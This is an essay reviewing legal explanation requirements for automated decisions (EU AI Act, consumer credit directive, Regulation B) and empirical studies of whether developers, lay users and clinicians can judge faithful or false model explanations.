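This GDPR right concerns decisions made solely by automated means, so it may not help someone whose application a recruiter rejected after looking at a model's ranking. Article 86 of the AI Act covers many such cases. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one for hiring or credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

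This wording does not expressly require an account of the computation. An employer could truthfully say that the model ranked the applicants and that the top ten got interviews, without saying why the model ranked a particular applicant eleventh. If the ranking effectively decided who got an interview, the reasons for it should arguably count as main elements of the decision. The CJEU might well agree, since it has interpreted "meaningful" in the GDPR to require an account of what the company actually did.

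Deployers can only explain what they know about a system. Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output, and to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". These instructions describe the system in general, so an employer could not learn from them why a hiring model gave one applicant a low rank.

It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's proposal for the delay postponed three sections of Chapter III, which contain Article 13 and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that wording it would still apply from the original date. However, a deployer could argue that nobody can invoke a right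 about high-risk systems until the rules defining those systems apply.

Consumer credit has its own rule in Article 18(8) of Directive 2023/2225, which applies from 20 November 2026. If a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. She can also give her point of view and request a review. As Górski observes, the duty applies whenever the assessment involves such processing, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee make the final decision.

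Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because the article covers only cases where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. This seems right for ordinary consumer loans. But the directive does not cover mortgages, so it cannot by itself exclude all credit scoring from Article 86.

The directive does not expressly require an explanation to match the model's computation either, though an explanation of the model's logic that gets it wrong would hardly comply. The directive also gives consumers a reason to want a faithful explanation, because lenders must base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A postcode flag may not qualify as such information, so the card-debt notice would hide a possible breach that the postcode notice would reveal.

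### Translating the AI Act into technical properties

None of these rules specifies which explanation method developers should use. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) translate the AI Act's articles into three groups of properties: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Robustness means that irrelevant changes to the input do not change the explanation much, and complexity concerns the explanation's length and detail. They treat completeness as part of faithfulness, so their mapping is easier to compare with other work when its parts are listed separately.

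| Property of the explanation | Article 86: explanations to affected people | Articles 13–14: information and oversight for deployers | Article 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only factors that influenced the output | Required | Preferable | Required |
| Leaves out only irrelevant factors | Required | Required | Required |
| Covers the model's full rationale | Not required | Required, within reason | Required |
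| Stays similar for similar cases | Required | Required | Required |
| Resists manipulation | Partly required | Required | Required |
| Is short | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Is detailed | Not required | Not required | Required |

On this reading, the amount of detail the law requires varies by audience much more than the accuracy it requires. But the requirements for Article 86 seem inconsistent. An explanation that omits only irrelevant factors has to mention every relevant one, so it could not be short for a model with hundreds of small influences. Since Article 86 refers to the "main elements" of a decision, a more natural reading is that the explanation must be true and include every major factor.

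Sovrano and colleagues also score ten explanation methods against each article. They give every method marks from 1 to 5 for each property, divide by 5, weight the properties by how strictly the law requires them, and average the three groups. For Article 86, the calculation is:

score = (faithfulness + robustness + shortness) / 3

SHAP scores 1.00 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for shortness, or 0.80 overall. Anchors comes second with 0.68, because its rules are very short but can change from one run to the next. LIME scores 0.40 overall.

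These scores are expert judgments, not measurements. The researchers asked ChatGPT for initial marks, then changed every one using the literature. The marks only compare the ten methods with each other. SHAP's top marks for faithfulness assume an exact calculation, but common approximations can be less faithful. The researchers found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the rankings, but in that check they did not vary the marks, which involve at least as much judgment. They also warn that the scores do not prove legal compliance.

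Averaging also lets a method offset low marks for faithfulness with high marks elsewhere. A hypothetical method with the lowest possible marks for faithfulness and full marks for everything else would score 0.73, higher than Anchors. Sovrano and colleagues call faithfulness part of a "non-negotiable baseline", so a minimum mark for it would fit their reading of the law better than an average.

### The actual reasons for a refusal

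Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender cannot merely say that her score was too low. According to the regulation's official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored".

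Under the interpretation, faithfulness also takes precedence over plausibility when the two conflict. A lender must disclose a real reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to her creditworthiness. The lender cannot leave out a principal reason. If the 575-point applicant lived in the United States, her lender would have to name the postcode.

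In other ways Regulation B requires less than the GDPR. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. An explanation can therefore comply and still leave out much of what the model did.

The interpretation also allows different ways of choosing the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just qualified, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose the averages for the loan model were as follows:

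| Factor | Refused applicant | Applicants who only just qualified | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +40 | +30 | +80 |
| Card debt | −15 | −10 | 0 |
| Postcode | −50 | −20 | −20 |

Compared with people who only just qualified, she falls furthest behind on postcode, by 30 points, and her income is above average. Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest behind on income, by 40 points, even though income added to her score. Both comparisons are accurate and the interpretation permits both, so the "actual" reasons for a refusal depend partly on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

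The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders cannot use an algorithm that is too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons. It noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders that use them must be able to validate them. In 2023 it added that lenders cannot pick the closest reason from a sample form if that reason does not reflect the actual reason. The circulars interpret existing law, so Regulation B would still require accurate reasons if the bureau withdrew the circulars.

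Bank supervisors also refer back to that duty. On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examining banks' use of generative AI and AI agents. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), explainability is one of the factors for rating how risky a use is. Explainability here means that someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for legal duties such as adverse action notices, which lenders send after refusing credit. The OCC gives real-time credit decisions as an example of the most critical of four tiers.

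The framework creates no new requirements, as the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) says the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Ordinary scoring models remain under separate model risk guidance, which the banking agencies revised in April 2026. With that revision, the OCC (2026) withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

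The new framework would be more relevant to a bank that used a language model to write its refusal notices. According to Legal 500, the OCC warns about invented statements on fees, rates, account status and policies. An invented reason for a refusal would breach Regulation B, even if the refusal was justified.

### Reviewing a medical recommendation

Some American medical software must explain its recommendations to avoid regulation as a medical device. Congress exempted certain software that advises health professionals, provided that those professionals can independently review the basis of its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the condition in its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, and recommends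 that software makers describe in plain language the logic behind the recommendations, the data used to develop the software and the evidence that it works.

This condition more clearly requires an intelligible basis than a faithful account of the computation. If software recommends a drug dose, a doctor can compare it with a published guideline, however the software calculated it. But if the software gives a statistical estimate of a patient's risk that appears in no guideline, she cannot check it this way, so her review depends on the stated basis being the real one.

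### Should lenders justify decisions instead?

Górski argues that technical explanations are the wrong standard for consumers, and he calls compliance through them a "regulatory fiction". Developers created these explanations to improve models. He cites studies in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP. A refused applicant needs information she can act on, and a list of weights may not provide it.

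Górski would instead require a justification, which sets out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connects them in a logical argument. His model is a court judgment. A judge has to give legal reasons for the result, but she isn't expected to describe her brain activity or passing thoughts during the case. Even if she follows an expert's opinion, she cannot just report that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that uses a credit score should likewise have to give legal reasons for its decision, not just report the score.

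He is right that a faithful explanation may be useless to its recipient, and that it does not show whether a decision was lawful. But a well-argued justification can still conceal why the lender refused the loan. The card-debt notice could cite the applicant's actual debt, the lender's published policy on debt and the law on responsible lending. It would look like a good justification, although the lender would have refused her even without card debt.

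The comparison with judges also has limits. A judge who writes reasons has considered the case, and an appeal court can overturn her decision if the reasons do not support it. A lender that automatically refuses everyone below 600 points considers only the score. If an employee writes a justification afterwards, showing that the justification is weak would not necessarily change the result, because the result never depended on it. The comparison works better when an employee weighs the score against other evidence and could decide differently.

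Górski discusses the SCHUFA case but not *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and this omission weakens his argument for replacing technical explanations. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU agreed that formulas are not enough for consumers, but it required a concise and intelligible account of the procedure actually applied. Górski's complaint that technical explanations can be unfaithful to the model is a reason to make them more accurate, not to replace them with text that need not be connected to the model.

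Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications, using the output of explanation methods and data about the case. He acknowledges that the models can invent facts and proposes adding logical rules that encode expert knowledge of how the scoring system works. These rules would help only if they described the system correctly, so his proposal still depends on a faithful explanation of the score.

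## What do developers and data scientists need from explanations?

A developer who looks into a refused loan usually wants to know whether the model has a fault she can fix. She is responsible for every applicant's score, so one refusal matters to her mainly as a clue to how the model scores other applicants.

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists in technology and finance who did not yet use explanation tools but described what they hoped to get from them. Most struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs. One wondered whether 5 features might work as well as 60. Others worried about drift, where the data a model receives after release gradually stops resembling its training data. One organisation could already measure how far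 each feature had drifted, but also wanted to know which drifting features affected the output.

Data scientists also have to persuade colleagues. In financial firms, internal risk and legal teams review every model before release, and data scientists there wanted explanations that would help show these teams that a model was sound.

One common fault is leakage, where a feature reveals the outcome in the training data but not in real use. Suppose a lender's old files record the date of the last debt collection letter. Only people who defaulted have one, so a model trained on these files can predict defaults almost perfectly in tests, but it will be useless for new applicants, who have no date yet. A feature attribution would expose the problem if it attributed the model's predictions almost entirely to this field.

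Retraining can introduce faults too. When a lender retrains its model on this year's applicants, the model may start to rely on different features even if its accuracy stays the same. The developer can compare each feature's average share of the score before and after retraining, and investigate changes such as the postcode flag deducting three times as many points.

### Many explanations, quickly

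These tasks require explanations of many cases. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) showed 11 data scientists explanations of 20 wrong predictions and asked how they would improve the model. Eight recognised that they could not do this effectively from so few cases.

Some explanations are easier to combine across cases than others. Developers can average the SHAP value for income over thousands of applicants because income means the same thing for every applicant. They cannot average heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the output, because the same pixel may show a mouth in one picture and a car seat in the next. Bhatt and colleagues describe an organisation that used heat maps to check how its models detected drivers' facial expressions. Its engineers could review the maps for one video but not for 100 million frames.

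Speed matters for the same reason. At one second per explanation, 100 million frames would take one computer more than three years. An insurer in the study wanted to find the past drivers who had most influenced each customer's predicted risk, but the calculation was too slow to use. When the insurer ran it anyway, the calculation often returned the same few unusual drivers for every customer.

Developers often accept approximate explanations because exact ones can take too much computation. An exact SHAP calculation has to consider every combination of features, and each added feature doubles the number of combinations. With 60 features there are more than a billion billion, so the usual software estimates the result.

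### When a rough hint is enough

A developer can often tolerate an explanation that might be wrong, because she can test it. If SHAP gives the postcode flag a large share in many refusals, she can switch the flag off, rerun the model on the same applicants and count how many results change to see whether the model depends on it. She can also retrain the model without the flag to see whether it can do as well on the remaining data, although the new model may learn the same pattern from something else, such as phone prefixes.

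Suppose a fast explanation method gives a developer ten hints about possible faults, of which three are right, and each takes twenty minutes to test. She can test them all and find the three faults in less than three and a half hours. A rejected applicant who was given one of the seven wrong hints as the reason could not rerun the model to check it.

But testing protects developers from false alarms much better than from missed faults. If a method gives no hint of a fault, the developer has nothing to test and may release the model believing it is sound.

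### What experts and end users say they want

*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 end users about how much faithfulness matters for different tasks. The end users, recruited online, had experience of investing. Participants rated twelve qualities of an explanation on a five-point scale from "not important" to "very important". Besides faithfulness and completeness, these included stability (similar explanations for similar cases), comprehensibility, compactness, personalization and openness about the explanation's own limits.

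Each expert considered one of five applications: investment, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or predicting reoffending. The application made no significant difference to their ratings, but the task did. The end users considered only investment, and they did not rate explanations for improving a model because most had no experience of that.

| Task | Who rated it | Faithfulness | Completeness | Comprehensibility | Compactness |
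|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a model | Experts | 4.61 | 3.67 | 3.94 | 3.42 |
| Auditing a model | Experts | 4.54 | 4.37 | 3.49 | 3.03 |
| Auditing a model | End users | 4.78 | 4.19 | 3.72 | 2.62 |
| Making a decision with its help | Experts | 4.14 | 3.11 | 3.97 | 3.31 |
| Making a decision with its help | End users | 4.31 | 3.59 | 4.19 | 2.84 |
| Assessing what a system can do | Experts | 4.09 | 3.23 | 4.20 | 4.00 |
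| Assessing what a system can do | End users | 4.12 | 3.69 | 4.28 | 3.12 |

Experts rated faithfulness highest for improving a model, followed by stability at 4.27. Personalization came last at 2.67. Interactivity, the ability to answer follow-up questions, scored only 3.33, and one participant explained that experts improving a model have the skills to investigate its behaviour without such help. Developers therefore seem to want at least as much faithfulness as other people, but in a form that would not suit most applicants, and they can do more of the interpreting themselves.

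The end users rated faithfulness slightly higher than the experts did in all five tasks that both groups considered. They gave compactness the lowest average rating of all twelve qualities, so the survey gives little support to the idea that lay users mainly want brevity.

For some tasks, other properties were rated above faithfulness. For assessing what a system can do, end users rated comprehensibility and personalization at 4.28 each and faithfulness at 4.12. Liao and colleagues conclude that people will compromise on faithfulness to some degree when they need to understand a system quickly. However, the gap is small, and when the researchers combined the two surveys, the rating for faithfulness in this task was not reliably below the highest one.

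One participant wrote that faithfulness was still important, but "some omission on details may be beneficial for first-comers". This suggests a different reading, since omitting details compromises completeness but not necessarily faithfulness. Experts' ratings of completeness also varied more by task (3.11 to 4.37) than their ratings of faithfulness (4.09 to 4.61). Among end users, the two varied about equally.

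Liao and colleagues warn that their samples were small and that opinions may not match behaviour. Survey participants did not have to trade one quality for another, so they could rate everything as very important. The experts were also not typical developers. Of the 35, 32 were researchers by job title and three were data scientists, though all but two said they had experience developing models.

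### Checking explanations against intuition

Studies of practice suggest that developers often judge explanations by their plausibility, whatever they say about faithfulness. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about thirty people on how their organisations used explanation tools, as well as data scientists who had no such tools. Most of the organisations using the tools belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group concerned with good practice, so they may have been more interested in explanations than most.

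Machine-learning engineers were the most common users of explanations, and mainly used them to check models before release. Organisations rarely showed explanations to the people affected by the models. Some explanations took too long to compute, and some could reveal private information about the training data. Organisations also worried that an explanation might reflect a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it.

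Organisations generally judged explanations by comparing them with the judgement of domain experts. A company that explained credit models for banks found that LIME's explanations often clashed with human intuition, and preferred SHAP. That may have been the right choice, since LIME's results can vary from one run to the next. But a clash with intuition can also mean that the explanation is faithful and the model is faulty, which a developer needs to know. A team that always prefers the more intuitive method will tend to miss such faults.

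Kaur and colleagues watched data scientists make a related mistake with an explanation that was faithful. They took American census data from 1994, planted problems that data scientists had described in interviews, and trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000. For example, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. The models learned that being 38 made a high income much more likely, and the charts correctly showed a spike at that age.

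Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed anything odd about the spike. One wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools partly because they were public and popular.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, the researchers showed about half of them charts with the feature names swapped, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident in the explanations, and they rated the model about as ready for release as the others did. Roughly two thirds of all participants considered it ready. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled.

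Technical training may encourage this kind of trust. Ehsan and colleagues showed people three robots that took the same actions but explained them differently. One robot gave only the numbers that determined its choices. People with and without a background in AI put unwarranted faith in those numbers, and those with the background were more prone to it.

### Can explanations reveal a planted bug?

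*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested the methods more directly by building faults into image classifiers. In one test, every bird in the training pictures was pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The model learned to rely on the backgrounds, and classified 97 per cent of empty ones as the animal that went with them. The feature attributions mostly highlighted the background, as they should have.

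The methods were less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers swapped the labels of a tenth of the training pictures, then compared each mislabelled picture's attribution with the one it received from a model trained on the correct label. The two attributions looked very similar, so a developer could not have used them to find the mistakes. Some methods also produced nearly the same attribution after the researchers replaced part of the model with random numbers.

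The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that identify dog breeds. When a model relied on backgrounds, most participants noticed that the attributions highlighted the wrong part of the picture. Even so, participants did not clearly reject the model, giving it median ratings of 2 or 3 out of 5, depending on the method. They firmly rejected models with other faults, but mainly because they saw that the predicted breeds were wrong. The researchers point out that people may rely more on the explanations in a field they know less about.

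In the test with birds and dogs, the researchers knew what they were looking for. A developer usually does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined this harder case. They used hand X-rays from which a model estimates a child's stage of development, and added a hospital's tag to all the images of children before puberty. To confirm that a model had learned to rely on the tag, they added it to other images and counted how many changed class:

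spurious score = images that switch to "pre-puberty" when the tag is added / images the model first put in another class

A model counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal tested. Similar tests used a striped pattern and a blurred background, and also knee X-rays and pictures of dogs.

When an image contained the tag, the attributions usually highlighted it. But a developer who does not suspect the tag may only look at images without one, where a heat map cannot highlight it. For most methods, the maps from spurious and normal models differed somewhat on such images, but this would hardly help in practice, because the developer has no normal model for comparison and nothing in the map suggests a tag. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

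The methods also raised false alarms, often highlighting the tag in models that did not rely on it. Guided Backprop, which was best at highlighting the tag in spurious models, was also among the most prone to this error.

The researchers then tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Without explanations, participants gave spurious models a median rating of 4 out of 5 for deployment. Explanations lowered this to 3 among people who had not been warned about spurious signals, which showed some doubt but not a clear rejection. Even among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected the spurious models, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a model relies on a concept the user names, such as "hospital tag", so the user has to suspect the concept first.

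*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare all kinds of post-hoc methods on spurious signals that the user does not know about, and argues that some of these methods may be effective. Even with an effective method, a person would have to notice the signal and act on it, which participants in both earlier user studies often failed to do.

Planted bugs are also simpler than many real ones, and *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that such evaluations may not transfer to real situations. All of these experiments used image classifiers or tabular data, so the results may not apply to developers who work with language models. In the systems tested, though, attributions were more useful for confirming a suspected problem than for revealing a new one. Developers therefore also need tests that do not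 depend on an explanation, such as checking a model's accuracy on images from another hospital.

### When the output reaches a customer or a court

A hint that helps a developer can mislead someone who takes it as a finding. Bhatt and colleagues describe how a bank's customer support staff could turn SHAP values into sentences such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". The software calculates each percentage by dividing the size of a feature's SHAP value by the total size of all the features' SHAP values, ignoring whether each feature counted for or against the applicant.

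For the refused applicant with 575 points, the shares are +40 for income, −15 for card debt and −50 for her postcode. Their sizes add up to 105, so the notice would tell her that her postcode decided 48 per cent of the refusal, her income 38 per cent and her card debt 14 per cent. She would probably conclude that her income had hurt her application, when it had helped. If the bank also gave each share's direction, it would correct that mistake but not the percentages.

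Those percentages depend on SHAP's starting point. If SHAP starts from the average applicant, as in the earlier example, income's share is zero and the postcode's rises from 48 to 77 per cent, although neither the model nor her file has changed. A developer can look up which starting point the software used, but the applicant may not know that there is one. She also can't work out from the percentages which change would have got her the loan.

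A court could be misled in a similar way. Suppose a patient sues a hospital over a missed diagnosis, and her lawyers present a heat map that highlights the hospital's tag, arguing that the model relied on the tag instead of the bone. The experiments with X-rays show that a map can highlight the tag even when the model doesn't use it. The hospital might respond with clean-looking maps of images that have no tag, but these would be equally weak evidence that the model is sound. A developer who saw either map could remove the tag from the patient's X-ray and run the model again. The court would need the result of that test too, and only someone with access to the model could provide it.

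## What do people without machine-learning training need, and can they spot a false explanation?

Unlike a developer, a refused loan applicant cannot rerun the lender's model to check an explanation, so she has to judge it by reading it. Doctors and fraud analysts who use a model at work are mostly in the same position, although they know the subject matter. Experiments suggest that both groups mainly judge whether an explanation looks sensible, and a false explanation can look as sensible as a true one.

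### What lay users say they want

Most people want important decisions to be explainable. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people who were not AI experts. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was for each of 20 AI systems to be explainable, even if it performed accurately. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising photos. Ratings did not differ significantly between systems that made the decision themselves and systems that only advised a person.

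Two follow-ups used samples that matched the American or British population by age, race and gender. The 258 Americans gave an average rating of 3.70 and the 246 Britons 3.68, and both groups rated high-stakes uses about 1.5 points above low-stakes ones. In a test of whether the stakes themselves made the difference, 84 people saw several versions of the same five systems, such as one that allocates vaccines. Higher stakes raised the rated importance of an explanation by 0.85 points, and scarcity of the resource raised it by 0.49.

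The answers changed when participants had to choose between accuracy and explainability. In the largest study, 1,344 Americans moved a slider between a model that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they favoured accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high, but the effect of higher stakes was only 0.06 standard deviations. It was 0.12 in an earlier version with 112 people, who saw the low-stakes and high-stakes cases together.

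This does not show that people would be content without explanations. One end of the slider was a model that is never accurate, which people have little reason to want. Nussberger and colleagues also concede that their definition of accuracy, which stressed mistakes, may have made accuracy seem more important. Participants also chose before any model had made a decision about them, whereas a refused applicant already has a decision and wants to know the reason for it.

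The trade-off was also between explanations and accuracy, not between true explanations and convincing ones. The first study defined an explainable system as one where it is "possible to know and to understand how an AI arrives at its decision". A false explanation does not meet that definition, even if it is easy to read. End users surveyed by Liao and colleagues also rated faithfulness highly and cared least about brevity. So lay users say they want a true account in plain language.

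### What lay users read into a true explanation

Even a faithful explanation can leave a lay reader with a false belief. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for models that predict the risk of a disease. Most participants (79 per cent) had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The models were simple enough for the researchers to read the explanations directly from them, so every explanation was faithful.

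For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it told them and another about something it left open.

| Explanation | What it tells the reader | Participants who understood this | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of two factors | How the prediction changes with their values | 85% | How important the two factors are |
| Feature importance | How much each factor counts across all patients | 68% | How each factor affected this patient |
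| Counterfactual | A change that would alter the prediction | 53% | How important the listed factors are |
| The model itself | How to work out a prediction | 50% | The combined effect of the factors |

Participants did much worse on questions the explanations did not settle. Even with counterfactuals, which had the best result, only 39 per cent recognised that the explanation left the question open. People who understood more of the information in the explanations were no better at noticing the gaps. Among participants shown feature importance or the model itself, those who read too much into the explanation were more confident than those who noticed the gap.

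Suppose the lender tells the applicant with 575 points that she would have got the loan if her income had earned 25 more points. That is true, but she may well conclude that her low income was the main reason for the refusal, even though income raised her score by 40 points. Feature importance can lead readers to make the error Górski warned about with aggregate weights, which is to mistake a fact about all cases for a fact about their own.

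The chart and feature importance were the easiest explanations to understand and to over-interpret. Harder formats would not solve this, because about half of the participants did not understand the counterfactual or the model itself. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits or adding a second explanation that covers what the first leaves out.

### Explanations with no basis in the model

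Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested false explanations directly in *My, my, how can I resist you?*. They asked 80 people to guess whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last in the contest. Participants read the lyrics, heard 20 seconds of the song and guessed. They then saw predictions attributed to an AI system that did not exist, and could change their answers. The researchers generated these predictions so that half were wrong and about half contradicted the participant's guess.

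Half of the participants also received an explanation of each prediction. For each one, the researchers picked a random line from the lyrics, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked for an explanation in ordinary language. In some explanations, ChatGPT praised the singer's delivery or the tempo, although the researchers had told participants that the system knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics.

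The explanations made almost no difference to people's decisions. When the system disagreed with them, participants in both groups switched to its answer only 8 per cent of the time on average. Those with explanations reported slightly more trust, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2, but the difference was not significant and only 31 people completed that questionnaire.

Nobody pointed out that the system could not have heard the singer. Of the 23 people who commented on the explanations, ten called them plausible to some degree and two called them implausible. Another five found them plausible but thought the system had too little information to predict well. One person noticed that explanations of different songs contradicted each other. A refused applicant who receives a single notice could not make that comparison.

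So false explanations can go unnoticed, but in this experiment they did not persuade people, perhaps because people were attached to answers they had already given. No group received faithful explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether people could have distinguished them from false ones.

A false explanation can do harm by hiding a fault that a true one would reveal. In an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, 47 law students judged an unfair model for bail decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) report in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that participants trusted the model almost ten times more when misleading explanations concealed its bias than when truthful ones revealed it. The students knew what an unfair bail decision was, but those who saw the misleading explanations had no sign that the model was unfair.

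Explanations can also help people for reasons unrelated to trust. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* describes cases in which a lay reader of a radiology report and the model were both wrong. After seeing the explanation for the model's wrong prediction, readers switched to the correct answer, apparently because the explanation made them reconsider their own judgement.

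### Clinicians and a biased model

The argument for faithful explanations in medicine depends on the assumption that doctors will distrust a prediction if the reason given for it is strange. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested something close to this assumption. According to the medical publication The Hospitalist, the researchers recruited hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without.

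Jabbour and colleagues found that accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the baseline with a normal model and explanations. With a systematically biased model, it fell 11.3 points. Adding explanations recovered only 2.3 points of that loss, a gain that could easily have been due to chance.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how explanations revealed a model's bias by highlighting irrelevant parts of the image, such as signs of low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians mostly failed to use this visible warning. Jabbour concludes that developers need to communicate a model's reasons in a way clinicians can understand.

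This weakens the claim that a faithful explanation will protect a patient from a faulty model. A false explanation is still worse, because a heat map that falsely highlighted the lungs would have removed the chance of noticing the fault.

Explanations may also add little when a model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own and 87.7 per cent with a model's predictions. Adding heat maps brought the figure to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant improvement over the predictions alone.

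### Do experts trust what is true of the model?

In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians had to work out for themselves whether an explanation revealed a fault. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, instead told participants how faithful each explanation was. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors whether they would recommend or reject a series of image classifiers. Each explanation came with a heat map and a faithfulness score. The heat map highlighted either the part of the picture an expert would look at or an irrelevant part. The score was either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95), and participants learned beforehand how to interpret it.

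The doctors and students each served as experts on one task and laypeople on the other. The doctors were the experts on chest X-rays. The students were the experts on telling male from female monarch butterflies, because the researchers had taught only them the difference. Recommendations ranged from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The table shows how much a sensible heat map or a high faithfulness score raised the average recommendation.

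| Change in the explanation | Doctors on X-rays (experts) | Students on butterflies (experts) | Students on X-rays (laypeople) | Doctors on butterflies (laypeople) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible map instead of odd map, high score | +1.81 | +1.50 | +0.23 | −0.10 |
| Sensible map instead of odd map, low score | +1.11 | +1.05 | 0.00 | +0.25 |
| High score instead of low score, sensible map | +0.82 | +0.50 | +0.32 | +0.45 |
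| High score instead of low score, odd map | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.80 |

Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople's trust depends on an explanation's faithfulness, while experts' trust depends on whether it agrees with what they already know. The evidence about experts is much stronger. All four effects of a sensible map on experts remained significant after correction for the study's 36 tests, but among laypeople only the effect of 0.80 for doctors judging butterflies did. Students judging X-rays paid little attention to the score, although one said they had relied on it because they lacked medical knowledge.

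Experts are right to penalise an odd heat map when its faithfulness score is high, because the model then has a real fault. But a map with a low score gives almost no information about the model, so whether it looks sensible should not matter. Sensible-looking maps with low scores still raised doctors' recommendations by 1.11 points. One doctor wrote that the heat maps mattered more than "any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness scores.

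Laypeople's apparent advantage would probably disappear outside the laboratory. They were shown a score that measured each explanation's faithfulness, so the experiment did not test whether they could detect an unfaithful explanation on their own. Refused applicants get no such score with their notice. The researchers also drew the heat maps by hand and invented the scores, which let them control the comparison but may make it less like real use.

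A difference in tasks may explain why doctors penalised irrelevant heat maps here, while clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues did not benefit from them. Han and colleagues asked doctors to judge a model, and the map was obvious evidence for that. Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to diagnose a patient, which a clinician can do while barely looking at the map.

### Fraud analysts on real transactions

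A study's realism can change its conclusion. In 2021, Jesus and colleagues tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts at a large online retailer and reported that the explanations significantly improved accuracy. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the work with the same three analysts and found no benefit (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, 2024).

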